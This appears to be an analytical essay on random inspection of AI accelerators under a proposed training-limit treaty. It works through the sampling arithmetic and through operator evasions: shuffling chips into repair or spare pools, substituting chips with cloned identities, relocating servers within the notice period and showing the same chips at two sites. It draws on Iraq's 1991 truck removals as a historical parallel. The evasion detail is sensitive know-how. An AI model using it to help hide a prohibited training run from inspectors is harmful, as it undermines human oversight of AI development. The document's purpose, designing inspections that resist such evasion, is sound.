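# Shuffling, substituting and relocating accelerators to evade random chip inspections

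## How random inspection of accelerators works and what it assumes

Random inspection of accelerators is a proposed method for checking compliance with an agreed limit on the training of large AI models. An accelerator is a specialised data-centre chip, such as Nvidia's H100, that does the arithmetic for training and running those models. The operator, who holds the chips, gives an inspector access to a random selection of them. The inspector, who may work for a government, an international body or an accredited auditing firm, reads a log of each selected chip's recent activity. A prohibited training run would use many chips at once, so a modest sample has a good chance of including at least one of them.

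Accelerators are small, valuable and easy to unplug. Whether random inspection works depends largely on what an operator can do with the hardware between the violation and the inspection.

### Why a large run occupies thousands of chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a detailed version of the idea. One projected model that Shavit considers would need 1.27 × 10^26 operations to train. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a single H100 running at full speed would take 1.47 million days, or about 4,000 years. About 4,000 of them would take a year, and finishing in two months would require more than 24,000. Real clusters need even more chips because no chip runs at full speed all the time.

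Memory is the other constraint, because the weights of a large model (the numbers that training adjusts) do not fit on one chip. Engineers split the weights into shards, put one shard on each chip and have the chips exchange results during training. This requires very fast links, which is the main reason developers train large models on data-centre accelerators. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips, compared with 64 for a high-end gaming card. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines large-scale use as thousands of chips for several months.

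Inspectors don't need to check every chip, because one implicated accelerator is enough to expose a prohibited training run. An implicated accelerator is a chip that took part in the run and whose log or tampered state shows it. Checking every chip would also take a very large workforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least a thousand chips a year, and at that pace it would take about 20,000 inspectors a full year to check them all once.

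### What the inspector looks at

First, to create the log, the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) briefly halts the chip at random moments and copies the shard of weights in its memory to storage that the operator keeps. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, which is a short string. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash, and in practice no other set of weights will produce it. The hash stays in memory that only the firmware can write to, or goes to a central server that the inspectors trust. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each copy.

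An inspector can learn very little from a hash alone, but it commits the operator to a particular set of weights. For each hash, the operator has to supply a matching training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and the intermediate versions of the model that led to those weights. The two sides then re-run selected stretches of the training on a computer cluster that both trust, so that the inspector never sees the raw data. Shavit admits that nobody yet has a provably secure way to tell a true transcript from a forged one.

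Inspectors draw their random sample from a list of chips and their owners, which Shavit calls a chip-owner directory and others more often call a registry. Tracking starts at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so monitors could count the output there and follow it through cutting and packaging. If parts go missing on the way, the last holder is responsible for them. When a finished chip reaches its buyer, its unique identifier is registered under the buyer's name, and the owner must report any later resale or damage. The random inspections also test the registry, since an operator who cannot produce a listed chip has to account for it.

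The inspection itself can happen in either of two places. Inspectors can travel to the data centre, which makes sense when several of the selected chips sit in one building. Or the operator can remove the storage drives and send the chips to a neutral site, an arrangement that may suit operators who do not want a rival government's staff walking through their halls. Either way the inspector does three things:

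1. Confirm that the serial number matches the one requested. This shows that the right chip is on the table and that the operator has not quietly sold it.
2. Read the log and compare its hashes with the transcripts the operator has reported.
3. Look for signs that someone has physically interfered with the logging mechanism.

Inspection depends heavily on detecting tampering. Shavit concedes that a well-resourced operator with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, but assumes that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from someone who later examines it. A tampered chip therefore counts as a hit, just as an incriminating log does.

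### The arithmetic of a sample

Suppose that a fraction f of the operator's chips is implicated, and that examining any one of them gives the run away. A single random draw misses with probability 1 − f. If the inspector makes s independent draws, they all miss with probability (1 − f)^s, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − f)^s

If one chip in a hundred is implicated, 100 draws have a 63 per cent chance of exposing the run, 230 draws a 90 per cent chance, and 459 draws a 99 per cent chance. The formula does not include the size of the stock, so inspectors need the same 230 draws for an operator with 20,000 chips as for one with two million, provided the implicated share is one per cent in both cases. A smaller share requires more draws. At one chip in a thousand, a 90 per cent chance of exposing the run takes about 2,300.

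Shavit's own formula adds two refinements. First, a chip may have taken part in the run without having logged a snapshot yet. If chips log one every ten days on average, about 95 per cent will hold one after a month, so the formula multiplies f by about 0.95. Second, inspections repeat every month, so a run that lasts a year has to go undetected in twelve of them.

Two simple ways to evade inspection fail because of how the sampling probabilities work. Using fewer chips for longer lowers f but exposes the run to more rounds of sampling. Shavit finds that these effects nearly cancel, so even making a run a hundred times longer cuts the probability of detection by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for a shorter time, in the hope that many will finish without a snapshot, makes detection more likely.

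Collusion is harder to deal with because several firms, perhaps on their government's orders, could each lend a few chips, making f tiny at any one of them. Shavit proposes treating the world's chips as a single stock, which is feasible only for the largest training runs. With ten million H100s in the world, catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take 2.43 million inspections a year, compared with about 6,000 for the projected run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations.

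Shavit estimated in 2023 that worldwide inspection would require 232,000 inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 at the time. The estimate was based on ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a target of catching any prohibited run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end, with 90 per cent probability. The stock of chips has since grown to twice what Shavit assumed. For a run of fixed size, the number of inspections needed rises in proportion to the stock, so the same calculation would now give roughly 470 inspectors, which is still a small agency.

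### Three premises and how an operator could break them

An inspector can use a random sample to judge an operator's conduct only if three assumptions hold: the list sampled from includes all of the operator's accelerators, the accelerator examined is the one selected, and nothing relevant changes between selection and examination. A different form of evasion violates each assumption.

In shuffling, the operator makes the sampled population incomplete by moving implicated accelerators into a pool that inspectors do not sample, such as spares or repair returns. For example, an operator records 400 chips from a prohibited run as faulty and awaiting return to the manufacturer, while the inspectors draw only from working racks. The chips may never leave the building, but f among the chips available for sampling has dropped to zero, so a bigger sample will not help. The remedy is to include these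 other pools in the draw and count the chips in them. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for a coalition led by the United States and China, includes them by treating broken, defective and surplus chips as working chips until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction.

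Substitution leaves the population of chips unchanged, but the operator presents a different object in place of the selected accelerator, usually with an identifier copied from the real one (a cloned identity). For example, inspectors ask for a chip by serial number, and the operator hands over an innocent chip of the same model with that number on its label. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn of this swap and of replicas that carry the right identifiers. They want inspectors to examine labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works. As a stronger check, they suggest having a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically, using a secret key stored inside it.

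Relocation exploits the notice period, the time between the operator learning what inspectors will examine and the inspectors examining it. The operator moves hardware from one site to another so that it is absent when inspectors look, or so that they count it twice. For example, if inspectors announce on Monday that they will visit a data centre on Thursday, the operator could truck the implicated racks on Tuesday night to a site they have already cleared. The obvious counter is to shorten the notice period. Keeping records of where chips move also helps. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would update their registers every 90 days and announce any planned transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead. The technical body would have to approve the transfer, and inspectors could watch it. An unannounced transfer would then be a violation regardless of what was on the chips.

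An operator may need to combine relocation with substitution. If it moves racks out of the building and the inspectors have a list of what should be there, it has to fill the gaps with something else.

All three evasions involve chips that the operator has declared. Each has a registry entry listing its owner and location, which a count, a key or a shipping record may eventually contradict. An undeclared chip has no entry to contradict, and a draw from the registry can never select it. Baker and colleagues treat accounting for the use of known data centres and looking for hidden data centres or collections of chips as separate problems. So do Koopmanschap and Barten, who think the second is much harder once the facilities are small. They report that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI could trace 15.7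 million of the 20.2 million chips to a named company. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to hunting for secret data centres. That is a reason to keep a good registry, but it doesn't help decide how to sample from it.

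### Where inspections stand in late 2026

Inspections of accelerators under a treaty remain a proposal. Of the eight schemes for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, in which one party can demand a visit to a place it suspects. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their own proposed treaty does not yet exist. Even if a treaty grants a right to inspect, its members may not use it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can call for short-notice inspections of any facility in any member state, which that state cannot refuse, but none has ever done so.

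Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though labour-intensive and no substitute for continuous monitoring. Inspectors could already read serial numbers, but the chips probably don't yet keep logs of the kind Shavit describes. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get round chip-based checks until there is substantial further research.

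The closest existing practice to random chip inspection is the export-control check. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, can send staff to see whether chips sold abroad are still where the licence says they should be, but these visits do not check what the chips have been computing. Avellar and Grunewald describe the visits as established and highly effective, but too expensive for routine use by an agency short of money and modern technology. They recommend checking the serial numbers of a random sample against the bureau's records. However, those records are a poor registry because they show cumulative shipments rather than what is in a building today. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs either; only data centres with a special "validated end user" status have to keep them. At most sites, then, the inspector cannot be sure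 which chips to sample from, even before the operator has moved any.

The number of shipments to track is growing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule published in November, extends licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. Congress may also add inspections. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require safeguards against the diversion of exported chips. A House committee approved the bill in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's text lists "periodic on-site audits or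 inventories" as one of several mechanisms the department could choose. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" does not mean random or short-notice, and that an operator who expects a visit can clear the site first. The objection is sound, but the wording may still change. On 3 December, senators were still trying to get a group of chip bills into the year-end defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

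## A worked example: one operator with 100,000 accelerators at ten sites

A hypothetical case shows how much each evasion gains. An operator owns 100,000 accelerators, 10,000 at each of ten sites, and has used 5,000 of them for a prohibited training run. An inspector examines 60 chips. These figures are close to a case that Shavit works out, in which an inspector examines 60 chips a year at an operator with 100,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a projected run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. That run would take 294 days on 5,000 H100s at full speed.

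To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every implicated chip has logged the run, that an honest examination always reveals it, and that the inspector makes all 60 draws in one round. One chip in 20 is implicated, so the basic formula gives a chance of 1 − 0.95^60, or 95.4 per cent, of drawing at least one implicated chip. The sample will contain three implicated chips on average.

### Shuffling chips into a repair pool

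The operator records 4,000 of the implicated chips as faulty and moves them to a storeroom to await return to the manufacturer. The inspector draws only from working racks, which now hold 96,000 chips, 1,000 of them implicated. The implicated share has dropped from 5 per cent to just over 1 per cent, so sixty draws now have a 47 per cent chance of exposing the run.

The inspector could restore the 95 per cent chance of finding an implicated chip by examining 287 chips instead of 60, but this would stop working if the operator also moved the last 1,000 implicated chips to the storeroom.

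Drawing from the registry solves the problem without a larger sample. The inspector picks 60 serial numbers from all 100,000, and the operator has to produce each of those chips, wherever it is. The chance of detection returns to 95.4 per cent because a chip in a repair crate still carries its log. On average, 2.4 of the 60 serial numbers will belong to chips in the storeroom, and there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one will. A missing chip has to count against the operator until it turns up. Otherwise, the operator could claim that any chip it wanted to hide had already gone back to the manufacturer.

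### Whether thousands of chips could really be in repair

An inspector can test that excuse against the rate at which such chips normally break. The best evidence on recent hardware comes from Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) followed Delta's 448 A100s for 895 days and its 608 H100s for 146 days. Staff replaced four A100s that would no longer boot and two H100s with memory faults. Those six replacements in 11.7 million GPU-hours amount to about 0.45 per cent of the chips a year.

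At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. The 4,000 chips in the storeroom would be enough for nine years of normal replacements, and all 5,000 would be enough for 11.

With only six replacements counted, the true rate could be as high as about 1 per cent a year, which would cut the 11 years to five. The count also leaves out the months before Delta opened to users, when staff replaced hardware during testing and errors were about ten times as frequent. An operator that has just opened a site therefore has a better excuse for replacing chips than one whose chips have run for a year.

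Other published rates are higher, some much higher. *DumpsterCluster* reports that one of 128 older V100 GPUs needed replacing in a year of use, a rate of 0.8 per cent. *SSH-Net* (2026) has data on 19,319 GPUs from the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019. Over nearly seven years, 4,220 of them failed at least once in one of two ways, either of which can lead to replacement according to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That is about 3 per cent a year.

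*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a far higher figure for Titan, 30 per cent a year, based on an estimate that Titan's GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. This is hard to reconcile with the failure records, because at that rate Titan's 18,688 GPUs would have failed about 39,000 times in seven years, nine times the number of first failures in the *SSH-Net* data.

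The highest rates for modern chips come from counts of failures rather than replacements. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes 58.7 per cent of them to GPU problems. The cluster had up to 16,384 H100s, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), so the annual rate of GPU problems was equal to about 10 per cent of the chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Meta training job on 100,000 GPUs, the number the operator in this example owns, has a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor.

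The table applies each rate to a stock of 100,000 chips.

| Source | What it counts | Rate per year | Number per year | Time to reach 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | GPUs replaced | 0.45% | 450 | 11 years |
| *DumpsterCluster* (2026) | GPUs replaced | 0.8% | 780 | 6 years |
| *SSH-Net* | First failures that can lead to replacement | 3% | 3,100 | 19 months |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Interruptions from GPU problems | 10% | 10,000 | 6 months |
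| Salpekar and colleagues | All failures of a training job | 29% | 29,000 | 2 months |
| *ReviveMoE*, on IBM | Hardware failures | 24–60% | 24,000–60,000 | 1 to 2.5 months |

An operator could use a figure from the bottom half of the table to make 5,000 faulty chips seem normal for a couple of months. But most failures do not require removing a chip. In the *DumpsterCluster* records, 50 of 58 incidents needed only a restart or a reset. *Leto* (2026) cites one study in which restarting the job on the same hardware was enough for 22.7 per cent of failures at ByteDance, and another, of 256 GPUs, in which it was enough for 73 per cent. Even when a GPU drops off its server's internal connection altogether, Lablup's listed remedy is to reboot the server. The same machine can also fail many times. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. The inspector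 should therefore ask how many chips the operator has replaced and ignore how often its jobs have crashed.

The number of chips in repair at once also depends on how long each repair takes. With 450 replacements a year and 30 days per repair, the storeroom would hold about 37 chips. If staff removed a whole eight-chip server for every faulty chip, it would hold about 290. Having 5,000 in repair at once would require the top of IBM's range, 5 per cent a month, and every failure would have to take a chip away for a month.

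Operators tend to have records that would settle whether reported chip failures are real. Meta tracks a hardware-swap rate for both its Nvidia and its AMD chips, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025) describes how researchers recovered each GPU's serial number, location and lifespan from inventory runs by Titan's staff. An inspector could compare a sudden rise in broken chips with several years of such records and with the manufacturer's list of returns. Shavit also proposes opening an investigation whenever an operator reports a large number of chips lost or destroyed.

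The operator could hide chips more easily among its spares. Lablup's cluster kept 3 of its 63 servers in reserve. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports four spare servers beside the 60 in use, and *DumpsterCluster* reports 10 per cent extra capacity. Cui and colleagues estimate from a simulation that a month-long job on 608 GPUs needs about 5 per cent extra. In a stock of 100,000, these proportions would be 4,800 to 9,100 chips, so the operator could call all 5,000 implicated chips spares without looking unusual.

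These are small clusters, and very large ones may need proportionally fewer spares; Salpekar and colleagues mention reserving "a few GPUs". Operators also set aside servers that are slow or suspected of a fault, as Lablup notes, so an idle machine isn't necessarily broken. An inspector can use failure statistics to discredit a claim that 5,000 chips are under repair, but not a claim that 5,000 are spares, so the draw has to include the spares.

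### Substitution after the draw

Suppose the inspector does draw the 60 serial numbers from the registry and sends them to the operator a few days before the examination. The operator checks the list against its own records and finds about three implicated chips. It presents three innocent chips with cloned identities in their place.

The operator needs few substitutes because it replaces only the implicated chips that the inspector has selected. In 97 draws out of 100, a sample of 60 will contain six or fewer of them. An operator with a million chips, 50,000 of them implicated, would still need only about three substitutes for a sample of that size. If the inspector instead draws the serial numbers on arrival and examines the chips at once, the operator with 100,000 chips has to prepare in advance for any of its 5,000 implicated chips to be selected.

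Whether the swap succeeds depends on the catch rate, q, the probability that the inspector notices a given substitution. For each draw:

- The chip called is implicated with probability f.
- The operator replaces it, and the inspector notices with probability q.
- The draw therefore exposes the operator with probability f × q.

With fq in place of f in the basic formula, the chance of catching at least one substitution in s independent draws is

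1 − (1 − fq)^s

With f at 5 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Catch rate q | Chance of detection with 60 chips | Chips needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 59 |
| 0.9 | 94% | 66 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 119 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 598 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 5,990 |

An inspector who notices 90% of substitutes does almost as well as one who notices them all. A 50% catch rate is still tolerable, because doubling the sample makes up for it. At 10%, the sample has to be ten times as large as it would be with no evasion.

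The formula probably overstates the chance of detection, because it treats each examination as an independent chance to spot a fake. An operator that makes all its substitutes by the same method may produce fakes that all pass the inspector's test or all fail it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the test can recognise this kind of fake, the chance of detection can't exceed 10 per cent, whether the inspector examines 60 chips or 6,000. More examinations help against careless fakes, but the inspector needs a different kind of test to catch well-made ones, such as a cryptographic check in addition to a look at the label.

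### Relocation and the notice period

The effect of relocation depends on where the implicated chips are. Suppose first that all 5,000 are at one site, because training works best over fast links, and that the inspector announces a visit there. The operator's staff can remove 40 servers an hour, each with eight chips. With four hours' notice they could remove 160 servers, or 1,280 chips, and with 24 hours' notice 960 servers, or 7,680 chips.

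The figure of 40 servers an hour is an assumption. Shavit describes the servers as easy to remove but doesn't say how long it takes. Ten crews would reach 40 an hour if each disconnected a server and wheeled it out every 15 minutes, which seems plausible for staff who know the building. Crews half as fast would remove half as many chips, or 640 in four hours and 3,840 in 24.

If the inspector samples whatever is on the floor, the operator gains almost nothing until it has removed nearly all the implicated chips:

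- After four hours, 3,720 of the 8,720 chips left are implicated, and 60 draws are practically certain to find one.
- After 12 hours, 1,160 of 6,160 are implicated, and detection is still practically certain.
- After 15 hours, only 200 implicated chips remain among 5,200, but the chance of detection is still about 90 per cent.
- After 15 hours and 38 minutes, the last implicated server is gone and the chance is zero.

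In this case, 12 hours' notice is therefore nearly as good for the inspector as four hours', while 24 hours' notice defeats the inspection completely. The inspector needs to know roughly how long clearing the site would take, and to arrive well within that time after giving notice.

Spreading the chips out favours the operator. If each of the ten sites has 500 implicated chips, staff at the site the inspector has chosen need to remove only 63 servers, which takes about 95 minutes, so four hours is far too long. Spreading a run over ten distant sites would slow the training, but Salpekar and colleagues describe single runs that span several nearby buildings. The inspector could respond by visiting several sites at once, so that the operator needs crews at all of them.

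Once the inspector samples by serial number, relocating chips doesn't help the operator unless it also presents substitutes. Half of the 10,000 serial numbers registered at the first site belong to implicated chips. If the operator has removed all 5,000, about 30 of the 60 chips the inspector asks to see will be missing. The operator can ask for time and truck them back, but they will still hold their logs.

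Substitution is harder in this case than when the sample is drawn across all ten sites, because the operator needs about 30 convincing fakes instead of three. Even if the inspector has only a 0.1 chance of catching each fake, the chance of catching at least one is 95 per cent, provided the examinations are independent. An inspector with a good reason to suspect one site can therefore make up for a weak identity check by drawing the whole sample from that site.

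To sample by serial number, the inspector needs a current list of the accelerators at the site. Avellar and Grunewald would have the operator supply an inventory with serial numbers and a map of the racks before an on-site inspection. If the inspector asks for these only when planning a visit, the operator learns of the visit from the request, and the notice period starts then. Requiring the operator to keep the list up to date at all times avoids this.

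### Showing the same chips at two sites

An operator that has emptied a site may want to refill it before an inspector counts the chips. Suppose the inspector visits a full site first and the emptied one a few days later. After the first visit, the operator moves all 10,000 chips to the emptied site and relabels them, a trick that nuclear inspectors call borrowing. The inspector finds the right number of chips at both sites, and no serial number appears twice.

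Hardware fingerprints, which are measurements of small manufacturing differences between chips, could reveal the repeat. The inspector fingerprints 60 chips at each site and looks for a match between the two sets. Each chip in the second set has a 60 in 10,000 chance of having been in the first, so the chance of finding at least one match is 1 − 0.994^60, or about 30 per cent. With 175 chips at each site, the chance is just over 95 per cent.

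Detection improves quickly because any chip in one set can match any chip in the other, so doubling both sets quadruples the number of possible pairs. The sample needed therefore grows only with the square root of the number of chips at a site. Four times as many chips per site would require about 350 fingerprints at each site.

The operator can lower its odds of being caught by borrowing fewer chips. If it moves only 5,000, just enough to replace the implicated ones, an inspector who fingerprints 60 chips at each site finds a repeat about 16 per cent of the time, and one who fingerprints 175 finds a repeat 78 per cent of the time. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 245 per site. The inspector can also leave too little time between visits for the operator to move the chips. At 40 servers an hour, staff need 31 hours just to remove 10,000 chips from the first building, before transporting and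 reinstalling them.

### What a larger sample would buy

An inspector with spare money could examine more chips. For each evasion, the table shows the effect of doubling the sample from 60 chips to 120, and the effect of a different change that keeps the sample at 60. The relocation row covers the case in which all 5,000 implicated chips are at the site the inspector visits.

| Evasion | 60 chips | 120 chips | 60 chips and another change |
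|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling 4,000 chips into a repair pool | 47% | 72% | 95% if the draw is from the registry |
| Substitution with q = 0.1 | 26% | 45% | 78% if q rises to 0.5 |
| Relocation with 24 hours' notice and a draw from the floor | 0% | 0% | Over 99.9% with four hours' notice |
| Showing 10,000 chips at two sites (sample taken at each) | 30% | 77% | Simultaneous visits prevent it |

The most important factor against shuffling is the share of the stock that the random draw can select. Against substitution it is the catch rate, and against relocation it is how the notice period compares with the time needed to clear the site. Sample size matters most only when the operator shows the same chips twice and the inspector cannot visit both sites at once.

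## Iraq, June 1991: uranium-enrichment equipment moved by truck ahead of inspectors

Iraqi crews moved uranium-enrichment equipment to keep it from UN inspectors twice in six days in June 1991. They first moved it out of an army barracks while soldiers kept the inspectors outside, and this move succeeded. They then drove it out of a second base while the inspectors argued at the gate, but the inspectors photographed this move.

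### The inspectors and what they were looking for

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in February, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April. Iraq had to declare everything it had for making nuclear weapons, as well as its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The Council made the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responsible for the nuclear inspections. It also created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the other weapons and to choose undeclared sites for the IAEA to visit.

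The first IAEA team arrived in May and inspected Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by a member of the agency's Iraq unit, reports that bombing had wrecked the buildings, the Iraqis had stripped them, and in one area somebody had scattered debris from elsewhere to cover the traces of earlier work.

The power supplies were harder to disguise. The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) lists a 7.4-megawatt connection to one building at Tuwaitha, far more than the building's declared purpose required. At Tarmiya, a hall that Iraq called a transformer factory had a supply of more than 100 megawatts. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied photographs of Tarmiya, and the inspectors came to suspect that Iraq was building calutrons.

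A calutron separates the lighter form of uranium, which bombs need, from the heavier one by firing a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The heavier atoms follow a wider curve than the lighter ones, and separate pockets collect each kind. The inspectors estimated output at one gram of highly enriched uranium per machine per day, so the five machines that Iraq may have run at Tuwaitha could have made no more than three kilograms in two years. A weapons programme therefore needs many calutrons, and the hall at Tarmiya had room for about 100.

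Each machine also needs very large magnets. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* describes the Iraqi ones as 40-ton discs 12 feet across. Moving them took cranes and tank transporters. Immediately after the May team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects just outside Tuwaitha. An Iraqi nuclear scientist who had defected to American troops also described a magnetic separation programme. By June the United States believed some of the equipment was at the Abu Ghraib army barracks in Baghdad.

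### Abu Ghraib, 22 to 26 June

A second team of 18 inspectors reached Baghdad on 22 June. Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA led it until 26 June, when David Kay took over. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Deception by Iraq Charged* (1991), the team told Iraq's foreign minister that it would name a site at 7 a.m. the next day and visit it before noon.

The inspectors reached Abu Ghraib at noon on Sunday. The Iraqis refused to let them into parts of the site for lack of written authorisation, but the inspectors could see cranes, trucks and forklifts at work there. On Monday the foreign ministry assured them it had solved the problem. On Tuesday soldiers turned them away again. By the time they got in on Wednesday 26 June, the work had stopped and the objects were gone.

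Iraq gave an innocent explanation that evening at the UN Security Council, according to the *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991). Its ambassador said that the visit had fallen on the Feast of the Sacrifice, a major Muslim holiday, that the war had destroyed the telephone system, and that the officer in charge had no orders to open the other parts of the base. The British delegate had already said that the holiday did not seem to have slowed the crews who removed the equipment. The American delegate said that at one point the inspectors had to step aside to let heavy moving equipment into the site.

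Iraq nominally had about five hours' warning. The foreign minister said that Iraq had arranged the eventual visit for 7 a.m. on 26 June, exactly three days after the team was due to name the site. By refusing entry, Iraq had extended its notice from five hours to 72. In the worked example above, 24 hours was enough to remove all the implicated chips from a site. A short notice period therefore offers little protection if the operator can extend it by refusing entry without a penalty.

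### Fallujah, 28 June

American intelligence told the inspectors where to go next. The Los Angeles Times reports that a US satellite recorded cranes lifting dozens of the discs onto tank transporters, which took them to another military camp. Washington sent a coded message to Kay through the team's base in Bahrain. The newspaper says Kay's team visited both camps on the same day, but according to UN records, the visits were two days apart.

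This time the inspectors gave no warning. Early on Friday 28 June they arrived at the gate of a military transport base near Fallujah, west of Baghdad. The commander said he had no orders to let them in, but Kay told PBS that the commander let some of them climb a water tower just inside the gate. About 90 seconds into the video they shot from the tower, transporters up to 90 feet long speed out of the back of the base.

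Kay had asked the Iraqis not to move any vehicles or equipment until the team had inspected them. They ignored the request, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1991). Two inspectors drove after the convoy, going round the camp through village markets and onto a motorway. Thorne says they found nearly 100 heavy vehicles. The Iraqis had left in such a hurry that many loads were partly uncovered and several trucks had stalled.

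UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, told reporters that the inspectors took photographs while soldiers fired into the air and tried to seize their cameras (Wireless File, *U.N. to Send Special Mission to Baghdad*, 1991). The European Stars and Stripes (1991) reported that nobody was hurt. The IAEA recognised coils, vacuum chambers and pole pieces (the massive steel parts of the magnets) in the photographs.

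The inspectors arrived without notice, but the Iraqis still got the equipment off the base. By Kay's account, they were already storing it on the transporters, so they needed only minutes to leave. Because they were surprised, they left in daylight, with the loads uncovered and inspectors watching. If nobody had been able to see the back exit, the team might have spent the morning at the gate and then toured an empty base. An operator could prepare in the same way by keeping servers with incriminating logs on a lorry. The servers couldn't be used for training while on the lorry, but they could leave as quickly as the magnets did.

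### What Iraq admitted and surrendered

The Security Council condemned Iraq the same day and demanded access to the objects on the trucks. It sent Ekéus, the IAEA's director general Hans Blix and the UN disarmament chief Yasushi Akashi to Baghdad. Their report, which the UN secretary-general forwarded to the Council (Pérez de Cuéllar, 1991, *Lettre datée du 4 juillet 1991*), describes what amounts to an attempt at substitution. On 1 and 2 July Iraq invited the inspectors to examine equipment at Fallujah, but the equipment did not include the objects they had seen on 28 June. Iraq then showed them wrecked equipment whose largest pieces came from nuclear research and had no use in making material for weapons.

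The inspectors could reject these items because they had seen the real ones. Specialists who searched a truck from the convoy several days later found nothing suspicious, according to a caption in the United Nations' *UN Team Carries out Inspections*.

The head of Iraq's atomic energy commission still denied that it had ever had an enrichment programme. Iraqi officials also complained about the lack of notice. The mission answered that inspectors would normally give suitable notice, but could inspect movable objects with little or none. It obtained a promise that inspectors could stop and search vehicles on the road.

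On 4 July the secretary-general told Iraq that only direct inspection of everything in the convoy would be enough. Pérez de Cuéllar (1991) informed the Council in *Lettre datée du 5 juillet 1991* that Saddam Hussein had promised a list within days. The list arrived on 7 July according to the IAEA, or 8 July according to Iraq. Iraq admitted in it to work on calutrons, two other enrichment methods and plutonium separation. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

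Most of the equipment lay in pits in the desert. The Iraqis had tried to blow some of it up, but the magnets' metal was too thick. They later laid coils and pole pieces out in a field for the inspectors, according to a photograph caption on exportcontrols.info. In November, the IAEA began systematically destroying the largest magnets.

Iraq did not surrender all of the equipment. In late September, the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) still listed foreign-made calutron parts and machines for winding magnet coils among the items inspectors had not found. Iraq had also secretly destroyed other weapons that summer.

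It is hard to say how much of this the photographs achieved. Iraq made its declaration nine days after the inspectors took them, but it also faced sanctions and the threat of American air strikes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Again Vows U.N. Access to Nuclear Sites*, President Bush had spent the week giving barely veiled warnings of military action. In its *Lettre datée du 15 juillet 1991* (1991), Iraq denied that it had given up its lists under pressure, which is hard to believe. The photographs did make Iraq's earlier denials untenable, and they gave the Council specific objects to demand.

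### Would the same methods catch a convoy of servers?

Servers are much easier to move unseen. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms. The 5,000 implicated chips in the worked example would fill 625 servers and weigh about 80 tonnes, roughly as much as two Iraqi magnets. By weight, four or five ordinary lorries could carry them. Staff could load the servers under a roof, at a dock where lorries come and go anyway, so satellite images would probably show nothing unusual, and inspectors would be much less likely to get a tip like the one that sent Kay to Fallujah.

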